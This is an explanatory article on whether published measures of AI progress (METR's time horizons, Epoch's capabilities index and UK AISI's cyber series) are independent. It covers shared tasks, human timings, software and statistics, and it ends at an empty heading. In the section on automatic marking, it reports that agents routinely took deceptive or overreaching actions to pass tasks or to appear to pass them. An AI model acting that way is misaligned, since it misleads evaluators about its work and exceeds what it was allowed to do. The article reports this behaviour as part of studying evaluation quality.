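# Shared tasks and reused data in published measures of AI progress

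## What the series measure and what it means for them to be independent

A capability series plots the scores that one method gives to successive AI models against their release dates. Governments, companies and journalists use these series to judge how fast AI is improving. METR, Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the International AI Safety Report are among the most cited publishers. All of them describe rapid progress, but they share tasks, software and methods, and some use one another's results. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than the number of charts suggests. Readers still often take it as independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, for instance, presents four measures together as evidence that progress sped up in 2024.

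### Who publishes them

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests models itself. Its staff connect a model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they launch six separate runs on each task. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks while being timed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

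Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) itself and takes other scores from outside leaderboards and developers' own reports. It combines all these scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation set up in 2023, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws mainly on the institute's own tests in cyber security, chemistry, biology and other fields, and occasionally on outside research. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check those tasks against anyone else's.

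An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, a review of published research. The report grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its writers summarise what others have measured, including capability trends, and run no models themselves.

### Time horizons and composite indices

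METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a model succeeds in 92% of its runs on tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, 59% on tasks of one hour and 19% on tasks of eight hours. The analyst fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, through these points:

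p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For the three success rates above, the curve crosses 50% at about 90 minutes, which is the model's 50% time horizon. It crosses 80% at about 18 minutes. That gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

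If a successor comes out seven months later and its horizon has doubled to three hours, the doubling time between the two is seven months. Across models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

A 90-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with that horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular 90-minute task. An agent running GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is a rough guide to what a model finds hard, so the measured horizon depends a good deal on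 which tasks are in the suite.

The ECI is a composite index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out its method, which is close to item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of their exams together, even when the students sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch estimates all of these at once from the table of scores. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can differ in slope. For example, a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The equation has nearly the same form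 as METR's. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on human completion times, while Epoch infers it from the models' own results.

### Where two series can share something

Two series can overlap at any stage from choosing a test to drawing a trend line, and the stage determines what carries over from one to the other.

| Layer | What two series may have in common | Error that can pass between them |
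|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The same test items, or items of one narrow kind | Items unusually easy or hard for AI; faulty scoring |
| Human timings | The same recorded times, or estimates made in the same way | Task lengths too long or too short |
| Scaffold and testing software | The same tools, limits and code for running models | Scores held down by a weak set-up; software faults |
| Models tested | The same releases | Gaps in coverage; models tuned to well-known tests |
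| Statistical method | The same curve, weights or analysis code | A wrong assumption about shape; coding mistakes |
| Choice of dates | The same start, end or break in the trend | A pace that holds only in that period |
| Published results | One body's scores as another's input | Any of the errors above |

How much an inherited error matters depends on whether a reader wants the level of a series or its slope. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues point out that a suite that happens to contain easy tasks likewise raises the estimates for all models together, which is why they trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic timing error as large as the spread between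 individual people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the recorded times were 1.26 times the true times for ten-minute tasks, and this ratio rose steadily, on a logarithmic scale, to 2 for 1,000-minute tasks. A true doubling time of seven months would then be measured as about 6.4 months. This kind of bias would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it. There is some evidence that it can be large. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with time estimates from other people, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. They suspect that the estimates understate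 how long the easier problems take. If they are right, any other series that used those estimates would also look too steep.

Statistical errors can also change the slope of a trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, which keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the old trend had been slightly too steep. A subtler problem is the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five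 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This is relevant to the UK AI Security Institute, which uses METR's method for its own cyber tasks. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, a range that covers much of Fithian's flat stretch. It is unknown whether the institute's tasks have a similar stretch, but if they did, it would not be visible with METR's method.

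Three of the bodies share software. UK AISI develops Inspect, an open-source framework for running tests on AI models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a move to Inspect from METR's in-house system, and Epoch AI uses Inspect for benchmarks it runs itself. A fault in Inspect could therefore affect results from all three. METR's new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is mildly reassuring, but METR enlarged its task suite at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. The scaffold probably matters more than the framework. UK AISI raised one leading model's success rate on its cyber development tasks by nearly ten percentage points by improving only the scaffold. METR chooses among several scaffolds, so two bodies can both use Inspect and still run a model quite differently.

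The series inevitably share models because they all follow the same few developers. This does no harm in itself, but it becomes a source of shared error when developers train their models towards well-known tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says this can lead the ECI to overestimate some models, and a second index with the same benchmarks would overestimate them too. A shared start date can also make series agree. METR's figures of 207 days for 2019 to 2025 and 143 days for 2024 models come from the same tasks and method, so two bodies that start their trend lines in 2024 will agree on a faster pace partly because of that choice.

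The most direct link between series is the reuse of published results. The ECI includes METR's time horizons as one of its 59 benchmarks. UK AISI's report cites METR's work to suggest that time horizons are also lengthening well outside cyber tasks. Citing UK AISI in support of METR on that point would be circular sourcing, which means citing one source in support of another when the first rests partly on the second.

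### Three meanings of independence

Organisational independence means the bodies have separate staff, money and management. METR and UK AISI are independent in this sense. Epoch's position is a little more mixed. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that the AI developer Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI and that some Google DeepMind researchers worked on it, though Epoch holds full rights over the index. Organisational independence guards against pressure and conflicts of interest, but not against an honest mistake that two bodies both make.

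Independent measurement means that each organization gathers its own data. UK AISI's cyber series is independent in this sense because the institute runs the models on its own tasks. But it uses METR's statistical method and relies on experts to estimate task length. METR also uses estimates for tasks where it lacks reliable human times. If experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the length of long tasks, both series will be wrong in the same direction.

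Two series have independent errors when a mistake in one gives no reason to expect a similar mistake in the other. Confirmation needs this, because a second result is informative only if it could have come out differently had the first been wrong. Suppose a reader has seen one series speed up and puts the odds at 3 to 1 that the change is real rather than a measurement artefact. A second series then speeds up too. If it would do so 90% of the time when the change is real, but only 20% of the time when the first result is an artefact, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, or from 75% to 93%. If a shared flaw raises that 20% to 80%, the odds rise only to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, even though the second chart looks the same.

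Gregory Lewis argues that something like this happened in 2024. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), he notes that METR's suite combines very short software tasks, called SWAA, with longer ones, mostly from a set called HCAST. He thinks a small gain in ability raises success more sharply on the longer tasks, which would make steady progress seem to accelerate as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. He says the ECI went through a similar change when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared, just as developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Both series could then bend at the same time without either being based on the other.

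Lewis calls his evidence for the ECI part of this explanation "far from conclusive", and METR's figures only partly support his account of the time horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that, without the SWAA tasks, growth in 2023–2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period. Applied to the 207-day trend, that gives a doubling time of roughly 170 days, well above the 143 days for 2024 models. The join between the task sets may account for some of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

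### Counting correlated series

A standard formula turns this reasoning into a number. Let each of n series equal the truth plus an error with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of the n series then has an error variance of (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), whereas the average of m fully independent series would have v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of series:

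m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four series count as four if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.7, they count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3. The typical error of their average is then only 12% smaller than that of a single series, whereas four independent series would halve it. A ρ of 0.7 means that 70% of the error variance in each series comes from a source common to all of them, which averaging cannot remove. Adding more series of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 1.4. Lowering ρ to 0.3 helps far more, because the original four then count as 2.1.

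The formula assumes that all series are equally noisy and all pairs equally correlated. Real series don't meet these assumptions, so its results are approximate. Using the correlation between scores for ρ is a worse mistake, because ρ is the correlation between errors. Two accurate series would rise together almost perfectly because they track the same models, even if their small remaining errors were unrelated. Lewis notes that the logarithm of METR's horizon correlates well with the ECI, but we would expect this whether or not they shared errors.

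Nobody can calculate ρ from the published charts, because nobody can observe a model's true capability. An analyst has to judge it from the layers the series share, or change one layer and see how much the results change, as ErnestScribbler did with the human timings. ρ also depends on which quantity is being estimated. Two series that rely on the same timings could have a high ρ for a given model's horizon and a much lower one for the doubling time, because an error that multiplies every timing by the same factor does not change the slope.

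## METR's task suite and what happened when part of it changed

In January 2026 METR changed part of its task suite, kept its statistical method and measured 14 models again. This update, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), shows how much a published trend can depend on the tasks used to measure it. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because of the kinds of tasks in the suite.

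### HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA

Kwa and colleagues assembled the original suite (TH1) from three sets, with 170 tasks in total.

| Set | Tasks in TH1 | Human time per task | Subject | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cyber security, general reasoning | Reaching the target score that human testers also aimed for |
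| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering | Matching the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work | The right answer |

SWAA is trivial for current models and RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so most of the information about these models comes from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). In one HCAST task, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Agents get written instructions, some starting files and a command line, and a program marks the result. Related tasks form families, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR weights each task by one over the square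 root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

The RE-Bench tasks are more open-ended. In one, the agent repairs a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. In another, it runs small experiments to predict the best balance between model size and training steps for a much larger run.

METR wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) because HCAST is too hard for old models such as GPT-2. A typical question is which of four files is most likely to contain a password. To avoid favouring any model, the writers drafted 71 questions without looking at how models did on them, then dropped five that more than one person got wrong. Most SWAA tasks take between two and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so Kwa and colleagues warn that they cannot measure horizons well between those ranges.

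METR developed all three sets, and many of the same people worked on each. David Rein and colleagues presented HCAST in a 2025 paper, and 18 of its 22 authors also co-wrote the time-horizon paper. METR has also published criteria for a task bounty, so outsiders may have written some of the tasks. The suite includes one task from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

Because the tasks have a common origin, they cover similar kinds of work. None involves other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. A program must be able to mark the answers, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the somewhat messier tasks than on the others, although performance improved at a similar pace on both. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when their work is graded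 holistically rather than algorithmically. Adding more HCAST tasks does not remove these limits, so TH1 and TH1.1 share them.

Automatic marking also gives agents a chance to cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and correct the scores. The final scores therefore depend partly on the reviewers' judgment, and another organization using the same tasks but different reviewers could get a different horizon.

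### Reuse of the tasks by others

METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, whether by accident or on purpose. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the full set has 189 tasks in 78 families, and that METR has published 11 of those families. The published families include building a basic web server, breaking into a database through a badly protected input field, and altering images just enough to fool a classifier.

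*Think Fast* estimates time horizons for models that have to answer without first reasoning in writing. One of its datasets reuses the 11 public families and METR's time estimates for them, which range from one to 450 minutes. Any error in those estimates therefore affects both METR's results and those in *Think Fast*. This part of *Think Fast* can show how much models lose without written reasoning, but it is a poor check on METR's task lengths.

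Developers can also run the public task families and report the scores in the system cards they publish with new models. These scores would still be based on METR's tasks, even if the developer did all the testing. A model may also have seen the public tasks in training, a risk that is mostly absent with the private tasks.

Outsiders cannot tell by comparing tasks whether the UK AI Security Institute's autonomy tests draw on HCAST or RE-Bench, because neither the institute nor METR publishes all of its tasks. If the institute did use METR's tasks, its autonomy results would add less to METR's than readers might expect, given that the institute has its own staff and does its own testing.

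METR and Epoch AI openly share one set of tasks, MirrorCode, which they built together. In this benchmark, agents recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR reports that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. If both organisations used MirrorCode results in their main series, a fault in its tasks would affect both series.

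### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper but had later passed its quality checks, and it removed 15 tasks. That left 155 tasks from the old suite, of which METR altered 53: it rewrote the definitions of 27, revised the human time estimates of 13 and did both for another 13. The other 102 stayed the same. Most of the changes and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could pass by cheating.

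| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days, partly from TH1 estimates |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. More precisely, the doubling time is about 20% shorter, down from 165 days to 131, which makes the growth rate about 26% higher. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 6.9 in a year, up from about 4.6. For progress since 2024, the yearly factor rises from about 10 to about 17.

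The near-identical figures since 2019 offer only limited reassurance. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it combined their TH1 estimates with the new ones. These three models form the early end of the trend line, so reusing their estimates limited how much the slope over the whole period could change. The combined line also fits the points slightly less well.

METR measured only 14 of the 33 models again. It says some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The results for seven of the 14 show where the steeper slope comes from.

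| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Under TH1.1, the horizon estimates for both GPT-4 versions fell and those for all the later models rose. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, released about two years later, the horizon grew 34-fold (5.1 doublings) under TH1 and 89-fold (6.5 doublings) under TH1.1. Nearly 90% of the extra growth comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, and the rest from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

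The suite also measures GPT-4's horizon poorly. The model's new estimates are just below four minutes, at the edge of the gap between SWAA and HCAST, and the 95% interval for the November version runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. The new figure isn't necessarily worse than the old one, which had an interval of four to 16 minutes. But a doubling time calculated from 2023 onward starts with these models, so a few short tasks can have a large effect on it.

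All these figures date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a regularisation mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses the October version of METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, roughly 8% less than the January figure.

### Why the new result is not a replication

The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval estimates how much the trend might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. It comes from a bootstrap, which draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the existing ones, recalculates the trend, and repeats this thousands of times. Because 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks come from the old suite, a result inside the interval is not enough to show a successful replication.

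A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all tasks count equally and each adds its own independent error. If two suites have n₁ and n₂ tasks, with k in common, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = k / √(n₁n₂) = 155 / √(170 × 228) ≈ 0.79

The formula for the effective number of series then gives 2 / (1 + 0.79), or about 1.1. If the 53 altered tasks count as new, the correlation is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.3. Even 1.3 is too high, because both versions also share a method, a testing team and most of their human timings.

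The overlap also makes the change in the trend more surprising. On the same assumptions, two separate suites of these sizes would typically give trends that differ by about 1.3 times the old trend's standard error. With 155 tasks in common, the typical gap would be only 0.6 standard errors. The actual gap, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1.9, which is about three times the typical gap for suites with this overlap, or twice if the altered tasks count as new. These ratios are somewhat too high, since the SWAA tasks in both suites provide little information about models released after 2023. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models. Even so, chance alone does not explain the gap very well.

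METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this is a natural result of updating a suite without rigid rules for selecting tasks. The calculation fits that view. If METR is right, the two versions measure slightly different things. METR regards the new suite as an improvement overall, with good reason. It has twice as many long tasks, and the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times. But better precision on one set of tasks does not show that another reasonable set would give the same trend.

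TH1.1 is more useful as a test of how sensitive the doubling time is to the choice of tasks. METR replaced or altered just over half the suite and kept most other things the same, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 5.4 months to 4.3. A one-month gap between two separate organizations' doubling times could therefore come from their choice of tasks alone, and a match to within a month could be partly luck.

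### Moving from Vivaria to Inspect

In the same update, METR switched from Vivaria, the testing software it developed in 2023, to UK AISI's Inspect. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
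| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

These differences are fairly large, but they go in both directions, and some are random variation between runs. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o's and o3's scores differed between Vivaria and Inspect by more than chance would explain, and both models did better under Vivaria. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts. Of the individual tasks, 51 had higher average scores under Vivaria and 31 under Inspect, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

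METR then ran three of the models on the new suite with both systems, and the results nearly matched. The horizons under Vivaria and Inspect were six and five minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. Changing only the tasks therefore raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 116. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 seems to be a similar case. METR measured it on the new tasks with Vivaria before the model was withdrawn, and its horizon still fell by 35%. These cases support METR's conclusion that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in TH1.1.

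Shared software is therefore a weak reason to expect METR, UK AISI and Epoch to make the same errors. METR's older results came from software that neither of the others had built, and switching to Inspect would not have changed the overall results much. However, the same team ran both systems, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake they made in both, such as setting too low a limit on how long an agent may work.

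METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of tests in the cloud, and says the platform's users include at least one unnamed government unit. The results of the Inspect comparison suggest that sharing software matters less than sharing a set of tasks would.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called TH1.1 nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks. By May, METR was warning that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for a very strong model depends on the few tasks it still fails, so a handful of badly chosen or badly timed tasks can move the newest points on the chart.

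In October METR's public data still came from TH1.1, and the last logged update was from May. The longer, more open-ended tasks arrived in November, when Kinniment and colleagues published an update with a title about capabilities "getting harder to measure". Some of the new work is hard for a program to score. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

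Scoring by METR's own researchers avoids one limit of the earlier suites, but the scores then depend on what those researchers consider good work. Other organisations could not reproduce such scores just by running the same tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said much more work was needed.

The latest reported doubling time is difficult to compare with earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. TH1.1 gave doubling times of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, so the new figure could mean faster or slower progress depending on which period it covers. Newsroom America says that the original plot showed a doubling every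 four months, whereas Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A reader who compares the two press figures would see a slight acceleration, from four months to 3.6, without knowing whether they cover the same years or the same tasks.

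## Human completion times as a shared yardstick

METR and UK AISI both measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and both use estimates where they have no recorded time. Recorded times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. Errors in the estimates could therefore lead both to similar results that overstate or understate the pace of progress.

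### How METR times people

For HCAST, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to a university in the world's top 100. In *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, Nathan Witkin notes that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each.

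A contractor works in the same computer environment as the AI agent, generally with the same instructions and tools, and tries to reach a target score as quickly as possible. METR records the screen and sound to prevent cheating. It paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all contractors spent on the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task that took four hours on average, a contractor earning $100 an hour would get $200 extra for succeeding and another $400 for being fastest.

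METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. The original paper drew on 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the effect of this choice at about 25%.

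METR handles its other two task sets differently. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, far too much for a two-second task. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the task length at eight hours and measured only how well contractors scored in that time. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised the score that models have to match.

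### Tasks that nobody timed

When nobody has finished a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate is based on evidence such as informal test runs and recorded times for similar tasks. The original suite had 21 tasks with estimated lengths, all from HCAST.

Most of the longest tasks have only estimated human completion times. METR had measured times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, but for only five of the 31 in TH1.1. The added long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, but those intervals are calculated as if every task length were exact, so they leave out the uncertainty in the estimates.

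METR paid contractors for at most eight hours on a task, which helps to explain the gap. The five timed tasks may be the five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1, which have a fixed length of eight hours. If so, METR has no recorded time for any HCAST task that long. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, has said he is surprised that critics don't discuss the untimed tasks more, because the problem will grow as tasks get longer.

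In its March analysis of modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated how noisy timed and estimated task lengths are. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The estimates are not averaged, but timed attempts can be. On the same assumptions, the geometric mean of three successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

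The UK institute faces a similar problem with its cyber tasks, which ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

| | METR, TH1.1 | UK AISI, narrow cyber suite |
|---|---|---|
| People timed | Contractors in software, machine learning and cyber security; METR staff for SWAA | Cyber experts |
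| Share of all tasks timed | Most | Over a third |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 31 | 6 |
| Recorded times for those tasks | Five tasks timed | A few attempts |
| Longest task | About 30 hours | 12 hours |
| Where there is no recorded time | Researcher's estimate, sometimes with an expert | Expert's estimate |

AISI acknowledges that its estimates could be too high or too low and that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. It still prefers human times to other measures of difficulty because it considers them more objective. That view is reasonable for the timed tasks, but less reasonable for a ten-hour task whose length an expert guessed.

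### What a timing error does to the doubling time

Let t be the true time a task takes and r the time on record, and suppose that

r = c·t^k

The constant c makes every recorded time too long or too short by the same factor. The exponent k describes an error that changes with task length. If k is 1.2, the ratio of recorded to true time grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in the true time. If k is below 1, the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer.

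METR's curve gives the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the true horizon. Replacing the true times with the recorded ones gives

p = σ((β/k)(log h_r − log r)), where h_r = c·h^k

This curve has the same form as the original but a different slope and a different horizon, h_r. It fits the recorded times exactly as well as the original fits the true ones, so testing more models on the same tasks would never expose the error.

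Now suppose the true horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months. After m months it is h₀·2^(m/D), and the measured horizon is

h_r = c·h₀^k·2^(km/D)

The constant c moves the whole trend line up or down without changing the doubling time, while k changes the measured doubling time from D to D/k. If the true doubling time is five months, the measured one is about 4.2 months when k is 1.2 and 6.25 months when k is 0.8. The 80% horizon changes in the same way, so the close match between METR's 50% and 80% trends does not rule out this error.

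If two organisations both have a k of 1.2 and the true doubling time is five months, both will report 4.2 months. If only one has the error, they will report 4.2 and 5.0 months. That gap is smaller than the change of about a month in METR's post-2023 doubling time when it updated its tasks. So we can learn little about k from either a match or a small mismatch between the two series.

The formula also helps interpret the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time about half as long as on METR's own tasks. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than the annotators expected, especially on the easiest problems, which implies a k above 1. But timing error alone would explain the whole gap only if k were about 2, which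 would mean that problems whose true lengths differed tenfold had estimates that differed a hundredfold. An error that large seems unlikely, so other differences between the tasks probably contributed.

METR argues that even an error that grows with task length would hardly affect its long-run trend, because its tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range. The formula supports this. If the ratio of recorded to true time doubled between the shortest and longest tasks, k would be about 1.08, and a seven-month doubling time would appear as 6.5 months. Recent trends cover a much narrower range, so the same error would distort them more. If the ratio doubled between 15 minutes and 25 hours, k would be 1.15, and a five-month doubling time would appear as about 4.3 months.

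A sudden change in the error can also look like faster progress. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that so few of the longer tasks have been timed that a consistent mistake in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose the true doubling time is five months and, over a year, the horizon moves from tasks with accurate times to tasks whose estimates are 50% too long. The chart would show about three doublings that year instead of 2.4, so the doubling time would appear to be four months.

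### Whether recorded times are too long or too short

The likely errors do not all bias the estimates in the same direction. Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the average leaves out people who struggle for a long time and then give up. Kwa and colleagues expect this to matter most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. They therefore think METR may be underestimating the pace of improvement, which corresponds to a k below 1.

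Short tasks have the opposite problem. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look too long but would hardly matter on an eight-hour task, so it also pushes k below 1.

Noise has a different effect. When measurements are noisy, the highest ones tend to be too high, so METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths. This would inflate the horizons of the newest models and make the end of the trend too steep. METR tried two ways of measuring the effect:

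- Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.
- Adding extra noise to the task lengths, then extrapolating back to a case with no noise, suggested a reduction of around 30% for the leading models. METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

A 30% reduction equals about half a doubling, or two months of progress if the doubling time is four months. The second method showed little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so most of the correction would apply to the last few points on the chart.

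The same effect could appear in UK AISI's series even if it shared no experts or data with METR's, because both series use the same method. Any suite with noisy task lengths will tend to have overestimates among its longest tasks, and UK AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

Results can also depend on how an analyst treats the untimed tasks. Barry built a version of METR's model that handled timed and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons from only the timed ones. His 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, and his 50% horizons were often somewhat higher. He cautions that most of these differences are within the uncertainty and that some of the increase probably comes from how he selected the data.

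### Criticism of METR's sample

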